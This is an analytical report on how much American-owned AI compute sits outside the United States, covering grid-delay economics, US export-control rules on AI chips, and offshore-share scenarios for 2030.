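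### Where the undocumented chips probably are

American companies have about 77,000 H100-equivalents of documented AI chips abroad, with 51,000 at CoreWeave in Norway and 26,000 at Microsoft in the UAE. That is under 3% of the 3 million from the chip records. Either the 3 million figure is much too high, or almost all of those chips are at locations that no site list covers.

The site lists cover much less of the world outside the United States. Epoch AI reports that its *AI data centers* covers 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. The republished data show 13.9 million H100-equivalents at that point, which implies a world stock of about 32 million, in line with the estimate from sales growth. The four foreign sites above with Epoch AI estimates and running chips hold about 710,000 H100-equivalents, only 12% of the 5.8 million that the import data put outside the United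 States and China. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, which are more likely to reveal large new campuses than a few thousand chips in an existing cloud data center.

Ordinary cloud regions could hold the rest. The Oxford census found 106 public cloud regions with accelerators outside the United States. Spreading 2.9 million H100-equivalents evenly across them would put about 27,000 in each, which would need about 22 MW if they were GB300s. That is plausible for a large cloud region, though American companies don't run all 106, so each of theirs would need to hold somewhat more. About 3 million could therefore be abroad without any well-known campus, though this calculation doesn't prove that they are.

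| Region | AI capacity running in late 2026 | Announced | Documented as American-owned and running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 2 GW | About 21 GW by 2031, including what is running | 42 MW |
| Malaysia | 240 to 473 MW at one site | Sites of several hundred MW | None; owner of the main site unknown |
| Japan | 9 MW in one public cluster; the rest unknown | Sites of several hundred MW | None |
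| India | Unknown | 5 GW | None |
| South Korea | Unknown | 4 GW | None |
| Australia | 41 MW at one site | Sites of several hundred MW | None |
| Canada | At most 0.1 GW in 2024 | 3.6 GW | None |
| Brazil | Unknown | 2.5 GW | None |
| Gulf, for comparison | About 43 MW | 12.6 GW | About 25 MW |

The announced column, excluding the Gulf, totals at least 36 GW, but most of that may never be built. *AI climate trajectories* projects only 48.5 GW of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2030, based on disclosed expansion plans. Three countries account for 81% of that, leaving about 9 GW for all the others. Most of the difference is probably because Europe 2031's list counts projects at nearly full size, even though their prospects vary widely. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that over 90% of the leading firms' future AI capacity will be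 in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

Two ways of estimating which region has the most American-owned chips abroad give different answers. By Synergy's count, Europe has about as much hyperscale capacity as all other countries outside the United States and China combined. If AI chips were distributed like ordinary servers, Europe would have the most by a wide margin.

The chip figures suggest that Americans own more AI compute in Asia outside China than in Europe. Europe has 5% of the world's AI compute, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If Americans own 56% to 75% of it, the range from the survey of foreign projects, they have 0.9 to 1.2 million. The import data leave 13% of the world's compute, or about 4.2 million H100-equivalents, for the other countries outside the United States and China. Subtracting a generous 0.6 million for Canada, Latin America, Africa and the Gulf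 leaves 3.6 million in Asia. Americans would have more compute in Europe only if they owned less than a third of the Asian total. If 0.7 million of that total is smuggled chips, the threshold rises to about 40%.

Chips in Asia seem less likely to be American-owned than chips in Europe, because Chinese customers, Japanese and Korean companies, and governments own or rent some of them. But an American share below a third would be low, given that American operators ran 56% of foreign AI projects by value. Europe's 5% is the weakest figure, because it comes from a list that leaves out general cloud data centers, where American companies probably keep many of their chips. If Europe had 8%, its total would equal Asia's, and it would probably hold more American-owned chips than Asia.

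Nusajaya has 584,000 H100-equivalents, about half as many as Americans probably own in all of Europe. A public record of who bought those chips would therefore improve the regional estimate more than any further work on the European sites.

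## What pushes American companies to build abroad, and what holds them back?

American companies keep most of their AI chips at home mainly because they can usually get electricity there sooner than elsewhere. They build abroad to be near customers and, in a few countries, to get power even faster or to use outside funding. No US rule limits the share of their chips they can put abroad. The Biden administration wrote such a limit in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. A newer rule, from November 2026, makes it easier for American companies than for foreign ones to bring chips into five countries, including Malaysia.

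### What a year's wait costs

A data center earns nothing until it has power, and in many countries the grid cannot supply a large new site for years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates how much the wait costs. It models the same 100 MW AI site in ten countries. For each, it estimates twelve years of revenue, subtracts the cost of chips, buildings, power, staff and taxes, and adds a final value for the site, set at eight times its average yearly earnings. It discounts future money by 6% a year, after inflation. The total for a US site is about $10 billion. The paper then changes one assumption at a time.

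| Change to a 100 MW site in the US | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Climate is hot instead of cool | $60 million |

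A one-year delay lowers the site's value by about 5.5%, a bigger loss than if the power price doubled. The researchers conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a year sooner. By their figures, it would break even at about 2.2 times the US price, or roughly 17 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7.5.

The price of power matters little because the chips bring in far more revenue than their electricity costs. The model assumes a site that rents out Nvidia GB200 chips for $10 an hour each, 70% of the time. If the site's 100 MW has to cover cooling as well, about 78 MW reaches the AI servers, enough for 39,000 chips at 2 kW each. Those chips would bring in about $200 million a month, while electricity for the whole site at full power would cost about $5.5 million.

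The UAE ranks first, the United States second, 3.5% behind, and Germany last. The researchers attribute the ranking mostly to speed, and grid waits do vary widely. The table shows their estimates next to the grid queues they collected from the International Energy Agency and local reports.

| Place | Months from approval to first operation | Reported wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | Not listed |
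| United States | 24 | 1–3 years; up to 7 in northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 | Not listed |
| Germany | 42 | Up to 7 years |
| Malaysia | Not modelled | Under 3 years |
| Tokyo region, Japan | Not modelled | More than 5 years |
| Netherlands | Not modelled | Up to 10 years |

The model's times are shorter than the grid queues partly because it averages two cases, one where the company waits for the grid and one where it generates its own power on site, usually with gas turbines, until it is connected.

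Electricity takes longer to get in most other countries than in the United States, which is a reason to build at home. The wait favours building abroad only where the host country is faster, as the UAE is, or if American projects slow down. If American projects took a year longer and nothing else changed, the United States would fall to fifth in speed, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

### Which assumptions drive the ranking

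The discount rate accounts for nearly all of the cost of delay. At a 6% rate, starting a $10 billion project a year later, with everything else unchanged, cuts its value by 5.7%, or about $570 million, close to the model's $543 million. At 3% the loss would be about half as large, and doubling the power price would matter more than a year's delay. At 12% the loss would be almost twice as large, so a neocloud that borrows at high rates should care more about speed than Google does. The model covers only one site's cash flow, so it leaves out the risk of falling behind rivals, which could make delay much worse for an AI developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that this risk matters.

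The ranking also assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country. This assumption probably matters most, because a 5% rise in revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's lead over the United States. The researchers checked what Google and Amazon charge for older AI chips in each country. Most prices were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. If a new site in Seoul could charge 23% more, its value would rise by nearly 40%, while the extra 16 months of waiting would lower it by perhaps 8%, so South Korea would rank above the UAE. The true advantage is probably smaller, because new capacity may bring Korean prices down and the prices are for answering users' requests, not for training. But a price gap of a few percent is enough to change the ranking.

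The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence in their estimate of the American waiting time and less in the others. For the United States, they used 20 projects tracked by Epoch AI, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They estimate 24 months because they expect later projects to take longer. On-site power keeps American projects fast, but it may become harder to get. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028, and buyers of large turbines wait two to three years or more.

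Speed also explains less of the UAE's lead than the paper suggests. A three-month delay costs $178 million, so the UAE's two-month head start is worth about $120 million, or 1.2% of the site's value, which is a third of the 3.5% lead. The rest must come from other factors in the model, such as taxes. The UAE's advantage could be larger for gigawatt sites, because they are hard to run on turbines alone and Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first.

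The model's ten countries don't include Malaysia, Norway, Portugal, Japan or Saudi Arabia, where American companies now use or plan large AI sites.

### The war and the UAE's lead

The ranking leaves out the war with Iran, which has since damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model the war separately. They assume that a short war would delay projects in the UAE by six months, raise construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10%, and require insurance against war damage costing 0.5% of the investment each year. A site there would then be worth 1.7% less than one in the United States. For a long war, they assume a one-year delay, a 20% rise in construction costs and insurance at 1% a year. The UAE would then fall to sixth, 7.8% behind the United States.

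The short-war scenario looks about right for the first phase of Stargate UAE, which is a few months behind schedule. The rest of the campus may be closer to the long-war scenario, since the fighting resumed in July and officials are considering splitting up the campus.

The insurance figures may be too low. The paper cites an estimate that the price of insurance in the Gulf rose to 5% of the insured value after the war began, five times the rate in the long-war case. At Epoch AI's cost for Stargate UAE, a 100 MW site with its chips costs about $3.8 billion. If the 5% is a yearly rate, insuring the whole site would cost $190 million a year, nearly a month's revenue. A company might insure only part of the site, and the price should fall if the fighting stops, but a company that insured fully at that price would have good reason to build in Texas instead.

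### Customers, foreign money and opposition at home

The most likely reason American companies have chips in ordinary cloud regions abroad is that customers want fast answers or local data storage. Host governments can add to this demand by requiring local storage or making foreign cloud companies work with local partners. Companies can put training runs wherever they get power first, which is usually in the United States.

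Foreign governments also offer tax breaks and faster approvals. The largest tax break described in the Carnegie paper is India's 20-year tax holiday for foreign operators that serve customers worldwide. It could save a 100 MW site more than $500 million, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year sooner. France has approved land in advance at twelve sites and has found four more near power stations, where a grid connection could be almost immediate. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer cheaper electricity and grid connections up to five years earlier.

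Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments waste money when they subsidise electricity for data centers, and they doubt that India's tax holiday is wise. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the cost of a site and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little. American states also give tax breaks, worth about $338 million to the site they model, so a foreign government has to offer more than that to gain an advantage. Approving sites faster costs the host government less than a subsidy and is worth as much to the company. Subsidies can also be slow. The European Union's plan to support up to five large AI centers attracted 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building.

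Foreign capital matters less to hyperscalers than to companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centers this year, and the model assumes that they pay from their own cash. An AI developer without such cash has more to gain from a Gulf partner that buys the chips, but the partner then owns them, as G42 probably will at Stargate UAE. So foreign money mostly helps American companies rent compute abroad, and does little to increase how much they own there.

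Local opposition in the United States could push more building abroad. Residents worry about electricity bills, pollution and jobs, and the Carnegie researchers warn that lawsuits and public distrust can delay a project for years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centers, which the researchers think is unlikely to pass. Delays are the more realistic threat, because the United States drops quickly in the ranking when its projects slow down. But opposition varies by state, so a company that meets it in Virginia can try Texas before looking abroad. Tariffs on servers also make building at home less attractive, but even the 20% tariff in the table costs only about a third as much as a one-year delay.

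### The limit that never took effect

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, published the AI diffusion rule. It would have set licence requirements for advanced AI chips worldwide and capped how much of their compute American companies with a new kind of approval could keep abroad. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the aim was to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

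The approval, called universal validated end user status, would have let a company build data centers in almost any country without a separate licence for each. In return it had to stay under three limits, which BIS set out in the rule's conditions:

- An American company could put no more than 50% of its AI computing power outside the United States.
- It could put no more than 25% outside the United States and a list of close allies.
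- It could put no more than 7% in any single country that was not on the list.

The list had 18 allies besides the United States, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It included Britain, Germany, Norway, Japan and South Korea, but not the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia or Portugal.

An American company that owned a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in countries such as the UAE and India, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so using the full 250,000 would have required at least four countries. It could then have put another 250,000 in allies such as Norway and Japan, or the full 500,000 if it had put nothing in the first group.

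The 7% limit would have been the tightest for large projects in the Gulf. To own all the chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE, about 253,000 H100-equivalents, a company would have needed 3.6 million in total. Only the largest owners have that many. To own the full gigawatt, it would have needed about 29 million, nearly the world's entire stock today. An Emirati company such as G42 could have applied for a separate approval with its own allowance, so the rule would have made Emirati ownership of the campus more likely.

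The 50% limit would have mattered much less. American companies together keep only about 10–20% of their AI compute abroad, and even Microsoft reports only 37% of all its assets there. Some companies may be closer to the limit, but there is no public count of any company's chips by country.

The limits covered all the chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. BIS told the owner of the chips, rather than the landlord or the operator, to apply for approval in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Chips that Microsoft rents from Nscale in Portugal would therefore have counted towards Nscale's limits instead of Microsoft's. BIS measured chips on the export-control scale, on which a GB300 scores nearly four times as much as an H100, so sending the newest chips abroad would have used up the allowance faster than a count in H100-equivalents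 suggests.

Approved companies would also have needed permission from BIS to do the largest training runs, those above 10^26 operations, outside the United States and allied countries. They could have adjusted finished models elsewhere without permission, as long as this took no more than a quarter of the original training computation. Every February and August, they would have had to send BIS a report on the chips at each of their facilities. From those reports, the government would have learned much about where American companies' chips are.

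Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. BIS formally repealed most of the original rule in its November 2026 rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal removed the limits on location, and nothing has replaced them.

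### The rule of November 2026

The new rule targets chip smuggling and Chinese companies' rental of computing abroad. Its two licence requirements took effect on 19 November.

The first is the license requirement for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS decides on each application case by case and considers how well the country enforces export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The exemption for American buyers also covers their foreign subsidiaries, but it depends on monthly reports from the exporter. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

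The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the four Southeast Asian countries had been hubs for smuggled or rented compute. Thailand, for example, hosted the GB300 servers that the Chinese company Moonshot used to train its Kimi K3 model, according to the White House. Fedasiuk called Brazil the outlier, though he said its rules on disclosing who runs a company are looser.

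The second requirement, which applies worldwide, is that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data center will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million points of computing power on the export-control scale, equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS adds together the computing power of sites that share work over a network. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as video ranking in an app, is exempt.

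### Does it favour American owners?

In the five countries, the rule probably does favour American companies. An American cloud company can ship chips to Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian or Singaporean company has to apply and wait. If the wait delayed the opening of a 100 MW site by three months, it would cost $178 million at the Carnegie model's American prices. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year under the rule and has been taking much longer to decide on licences in recent years. Lenders and tenants may also prefer an owner whose chips are sure to arrive.

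The advantage could be large because much of the region's demand for chips is now unmet. A disclosure in the House of Representatives showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS had returned the applications without acting on them. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the two companies applied for more than a third as much compute as the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents that American companies own abroad. If American companies took over the buildings and power meant for those chips, they would own much more compute abroad.

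They may not want to, since much of the demand in Johor was Chinese. By ChinaTalk's count, Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October at sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. The worldwide requirement also applies to American owners, so they can't simply take over these customers. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Oracle also has a site in Batam that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. An American owner that loses such tenants has to find others or stop expanding. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule doesn't yet cover Chinese companies renting in the United States. If those companies move their work there, American owners could gain customers at home and lose them abroad.

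Foreign owners also have ways around the disadvantage. Landlords such as DayOne can rent space to American companies that bring their own chips, so the chips at a site can become American-owned while the site stays foreign-owned. Some foreign owners may keep their Chinese customers through the exemption for recommendation systems. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, and how much of that customer's work qualifies depends on how strictly BIS interprets the exemption.

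The rule's effect also depends on whom BIS accepts as the end user. Before the rule came out, The Information reported that it would exempt data centers operated by American companies, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The exemption in the final text depends instead on where the "ultimate consignee" or "end user" is headquartered. If BIS accepts an American tenant as the end user, a Malaysian company could import chips without a licence and rent them to Microsoft, and the rule would favour American customers as much as American owners.

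Outside the five countries, the rule gives American owners little or no advantage. In the UAE, BIS presumes that it will approve applications, and a separate July 2026 rule gives the country more favourable treatment, so Emirati companies can buy chips almost as easily as American companies can. European owners gain nothing and lose little unless they have Chinese customers. The rule should somewhat raise the American share of new chips in Southeast Asia, but it could also reduce the total number sent there. The size of both effects depends on enforcement.

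### Selling American AI abroad

The Trump administration also promotes AI exports directly. A July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, told the Commerce Department to set up a programme for groups of American companies that offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, AI models and applications. Selected packages can get support such as federal loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk. Unlike the diffusion rule, which tried to keep most computing power at home and with close allies, the programme uses public money to put more of it abroad.

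The programme will increase American-controlled compute only where the American company keeps the chips, as cloud companies usually do, rather than selling servers to a foreign government. In Malaysia and Indonesia, the November rule encourages American companies to sell cloud services instead of chips, because selling chips to a local buyer requires a licence.

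## What share could be abroad by 2030?

American companies will probably have between 8% and 25% of their AI compute abroad in 2030, most likely in the low to middle teens. Today's share, estimated at about 13%, hardly affects this forecast, because if the stock keeps growing at its present rate, the chips now running will make up less than 3% of it in 2030. The 2030 share depends almost entirely on where companies put chips they haven't bought yet. Even the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would add only a few percentage points, and none if the Emirati company G42 owns the chips.

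### Why today's share hardly matters

A short formula links mid-2026 to mid-2030. S(now) is the offshore share today, G is the factor by which American-owned compute grows over the four years, and a is the offshore share of what companies add in that time. Suppose they own 100 units now. In 2030 they own 100 × G, of which 100 × (G − 1) is new. The amount abroad is 100 × S(now) plus a × 100 × (G − 1), and dividing by the total gives

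S(2030) = S(now)/G + a(1 − 1/G).

The growth rate used earlier, 2.5 times a year, is for chip sales, but the total stock has grown at nearly the same rate. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, cites Epoch AI's figure that the total for all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If American-owned compute grows as fast as the world's, at 2.5 times a year, G is 2.5⁴, or about 39.

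With 13% abroad now, today's stock contributes 13/39, or 0.3 points, to the share in 2030. If companies put 8% of new chips abroad, the share in 2030 is 8.1%, and if they put 25% abroad, it is 24.7%. Today's share could be anything from 10% to 20%, but that range changes the result by only a quarter of a point. The formula ignores chips that companies retire. Most of those will be old, so counting them would further reduce the weight of today's stock.

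The average a depends mostly on the last year. If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a stock of 1 becomes 2.5, 6.25, 15.6 and then 39 over four years, so 62% of everything companies add by mid-2030 arrives in the final twelve months. A large foreign site that opens in 2027 will therefore have little effect on the 2030 share unless its owner keeps expanding it.

The growth rate may not last. Epoch AI says it was about 6 times a year in 2023, and there are signs that it has slowed further since 2024, though these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Emberson's older *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The table applies the formula to a range of rates, with a starting share of 13% abroad.

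| Growth of the stock per year | G over four years | Weight of today's stock | Share in 2030 if a = 8% | Share in 2030 if a = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 3.3 times | 119 | 0.8% | 8.0% | 24.9% |
| Compute, 2.5 times | 39 | 2.6% | 8.1% | 24.7% |
| Compute, 2 times | 16 | 6.3% | 8.3% | 24.3% |
| Compute, 1.5 times | 5.1 | 20% | 9.0% | 22.6% |
| Gigawatts, 1.75 times | 9.4 | 11% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
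| Gigawatts, 1.23 times | 2.3 | 43% | 10.2% | 19.8% |

### The same calculation in gigawatts

Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (a factor of 3.3 a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (a factor of 2.3 a year). Compute per watt at the largest sites has therefore risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If it rose that fast across the whole stock while total compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, power would grow by a factor of about 1.75 a year, as in the fifth row of the table.

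Newer chips provide more compute per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW of power. It expects OpenAI's 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi to hold 2.02 million, nearly three times as many, because most of its chips will be newer. The offshore share is probably a little higher in gigawatts than in compute, because American companies put a larger share of their chips abroad in 2022–2024 and those older chips use more power for the same work.

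The last row of the table comes from disclosed building plans. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* puts AI-oriented data centers at 13.8 GW in 2024 and 48.5 GW in 2030, growth of 23% a year. At that rate, today's sites would make up 43% of the total in 2030.

The disclosed plans are inconsistent with the trend in chip sales continuing to 2030. The world's stock of about 32 million H100-equivalents needs roughly 26 GW, at the earlier rate of 1.25 million per gigawatt. Growth of 1.75 times a year would bring that to about 240 GW in 2030, five times the disclosed plans. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that an earlier stock of over 15 million needed more than 10 GW, which would put today's figure nearer 21 GW.

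The starting stock of compute is also uncertain. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 sites held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, but the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction. An error in the starting stock would change the estimated gigawatts abroad but hardly affect the share.

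The scenarios below assume that the world has 100 GW of AI compute in 2030 and that American companies own about 80 GW of it, keeping their present 80% share. The total is roughly the geometric mean of the plans and the trend. Compute would roughly double every year, so the scenarios use a G of 16.

### What the published projections imply

No published projection forecasts what share of American-owned compute will be abroad. The projections forecast where data centers will be, so calculating that share also requires an estimate of how many of the foreign ones Americans will own. The survey of foreign data center projects described earlier gives a range of 56% to 75% for American ownership.

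The 48.5 GW study is the most careful of them. It uses an inventory of 9,946 data centers compiled from public documents. Owners rarely publish which data centers are for AI, but the study found direct evidence at 181 sites. It then used a decision-tree model, trained on features such as power density and liquid cooling, to find similar sites. For 2030 it added documented expansion plans and discounted each project according to how far along it was. The result is 391 AI-oriented facilities, which make up 4% of the inventory but 29% of its power.

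The United States has 35.3 GW of that capacity, or 73%, up from 67% in 2024. China has 2.5 GW, Britain 1.4 GW and all other countries 9.3 GW. Between 2024 and 2030, AI data centers' electricity use rises from small bases by 28-fold in Britain, about tenfold in India and eightfold in Malaysia, compared with 4.7-fold in the United States. But the four largest campuses, all in the United States, have 10.1 GW, almost as much as every country outside the United States and China combined (10.7 GW). If Americans own 56–75% of that 10.7 GW, and foreigners own 3% of the capacity in the United States, 15–19% of American-owned capacity is offshore.

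The study ranks Britain third, with 1.4 GW in 2030. The UAE ranks lower, so the study can count at most 1.4 GW there, or 28% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note from economists at the US Federal Reserve, gives a very different result. It adds up the existing and planned AI clusters in Epoch AI's database, measured in 16-bit operations per second. An H100 does about 10^15 of these. Converted to H100s, the totals for 2030 in the note's *Accessible Data* are about 41 million in the United States, 2.6 million in the European Union and 32 million in the rest of the world. The note leaves out China because too little is known about its plans. Without China, 46% of the total is outside the United States, compared with 17% of the clusters that existed in July 2025.

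Most of that increase seems to come from one campus in the UAE. The rest-of-world total grows by about 22 million H100s in 2030 alone. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts, lists more than 23 million H100-equivalents in the UAE and 39.6 million in the United States. It presents these as existing compute, but it also lists only about 188,000 chips in the UAE, which would make each chip equal to more than 120 H100s, so its figures must include plans. Because its American total is close to the Federal Reserve's, the UAE is probably about 70% of the Federal Reserve's rest-of-world figure.

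The UAE has 23 million H100-equivalents on Voronoi's list of planned clusters. At 5 GW, that would be 4,600 per megawatt, twice what Epoch AI expects for the later buildings of OpenAI's cluster. Without the UAE, about 23% of the planned compute would be outside the United States. Excluding Saudi Arabia's 7 million as well would lower the share to 11%.

In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) published regional projections for data centers of all kinds. ABP Live, an Indian news site, reports that the IEA expects their electricity use to rise from about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. The United States accounts for 240 TWh of the increase, China for 175 and Europe for 45, which leaves about 70 for everyone else. The American share of data center electricity stays at about 45%. The combined share of all countries except the United States and China falls from about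 31% to 26%, because China's use grows faster than theirs.

The IEA's total equals an average draw of 108 GW. If the world had 100 GW of AI computers, little of that would be left for ordinary data centers, so the scenarios below assume that the IEA's projection is too low.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* projects that electricity use by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will rise from 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. The study used a language model to predict where the companies would build, based on company reports, policy documents and news from 2015 to 2025. In this projection, Ireland is the only foreign location among the five largest, with over 15 TWh, or about 6% of the total. The other four are Oregon, Virginia, Iowa and Texas.

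The study doesn't give a US share, and its ranking is weak evidence about where the chips will go. It ranks locations partly by how positively documents describe them, so a country that advertises heavily to investors may score higher than one where companies are building with little publicity. The sentiment score can also be negative, in which case the published formula would give a negative probability. The study projects that data centers could use nearly half of Ireland's electricity generation, but it calculates this after choosing the sites, so grid limits do not appear to move any of them elsewhere. It also assumes that companies expand capacity by 10–20% a year, far below the recent growth in AI chips.

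| Projection | What it counts | US share | Outside the US and China | Implied offshore share of American compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI climate trajectories* | Disclosed AI capacity in 2030, in GW | 73% | 22% | 15–19% |
| Federal Reserve | Planned clusters by 2030, without China | 54% | 46% | 33–40% |
| Federal Reserve, without the UAE | The same, minus 23 million H100s | 77% | 23% | 14–18% |
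| IEA | Growth in electricity use of all data centers, 2024–2030 | 45% | 22% | about 19% |

The last column applies the 56–75% range to the AI projections. For the IEA it uses 48%, the American operators' share of foreign data centers of all kinds. The projections imply an offshore share of 14–19%, except where the Abu Dhabi campus is counted in full. That is a little above today's 13%, but the figures are close partly because the same ownership shares are used each time.

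### Why lists of plans mislead

Lists of planned data centers undercount future capacity because companies can plan and build new sites after the lists are made. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. A company opening a site in 2030 may not choose the land until 2028, so a list made in 2026 would miss it. The planned clusters in the Federal Reserve's data total about 76 million H100s. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year, it would reach about 500 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030, and these plans would cover about 15% of it.

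The missing sites are more likely to be in the United States. Governments in the Gulf and India announce national projects many years ahead, partly to attract tenants and lenders. Hyperscalers have less reason to, since an early announcement can raise land prices and alert rivals. The Federal Reserve's data include no new American clusters in 2028 or 2029, while the total for the rest of the world more than quadruples in those two years. As a result, the share of planned compute outside China that is outside the United States rises from 15% at the end of 2027 to 40% at the end of 2028. At least one large American cluster will very likely open in 2028 or 2029, so most of that jump must come from differences in how early projects are announced.

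Lists also miss gradual growth. Cloud companies rarely announce adding a few thousand chips to a data center in Tokyo or Frankfurt, and most American-owned chips abroad are probably in places like these. *AI climate trajectories* treats general data centers without evidence of AI hardware as unresolved, and includes them only if their design resembles that of known AI sites. Missing these chips makes estimates of the foreign share too low, while early announcements make them too high. Early announcements probably have the larger effect in lists that count projects at full size.

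Two sources give very different figures for Europe. The Federal Reserve's figure for the European Union is equivalent to 2.6 million H100s, which would need about 2 GW if the chips were GB300s. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 GW by 2031, using a database that also covers Britain and Norway. The Federal Reserve's note uses data from December 2025, so newer announcements explain some of the gap, but most of it must come from differences in what each source counts. In the note, de Soyres and colleagues warn that their planned figures are not a forecast, and estimate that the database they used covers only 10–20% of existing capacity.

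### Three scenarios

The formula needs a value for a, and the shipment records offer a way to estimate it. The earlier calculation of today's share also works for new chips alone, using the US share of new compute and the American-owned share of new compute. The hyperscalers raised their share of the world's stock from 63% to 71% in seven quarters, while the stock grew roughly fivefold. To do that, they must have taken about 73% of the new compute. Adding 9 points for other American owners gives 82%. If foreigners own 3% of the new compute in the United States, then

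a = 1 − (US share of new compute × 0.97) / 0.82.

| Scenario | US share of new compute | a | Share of compute abroad in 2030 | Gigawatts abroad in 2030 | New gigawatts abroad, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 78% | 8% | 8% | 7 | 5 |
| Steady share | 73.5% | 13% | 13% | 10 | 8 |
| Overflow | 63.5% | 25% | 24% | 18 | 15 |

The gigawatt figures assume that American companies own about 20 GW now, of which 2.7 GW are abroad, and will own 80 GW in 2030. If compute keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the share abroad in each scenario barely changes, but the gigawatt figures roughly double.

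**Concentration.** This scenario assumes that the United States keeps receiving at least 78% of new compute, its share in the first half of 2026. It might do so partly because chips are scarce. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chip production now limits the AI buildout. Companies that can't get enough chips will probably install the ones they have where power is ready and customers are waiting, which for most is the United States.

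Even this scenario needs 5 GW of new American-owned capacity abroad, and the known projects total only about 2.4 GW. In the Gulf, Microsoft is adding 200 MW with G42, Amazon is adding 50 MW in Saudi Arabia, and Microsoft's other spending would buy at most 260 MW. Microsoft and Google plan about 110 MW in Sweden and Finland. ABP Live reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also announced more than $67.5 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure in India, which would buy at most 1.8 GW at about $38 million per megawatt including chips. The rest of the 5 GW would have to come from growth in ordinary cloud regions.

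In the **steady share** scenario, companies put the same share of new chips abroad as they have there today, which requires the share of new compute built in the US to fall back to about 73.5%. This would take more than the 2.4 GW of known projects. xAI would have to finish its 500 MW site in Saudi Arabia and own the chips. Google and Microsoft would have to take about half of the 4 GW in Abu Dhabi that has no confirmed tenant. American companies would also need about 3 GW more in Europe and Asia, mostly at sites they haven't announced.

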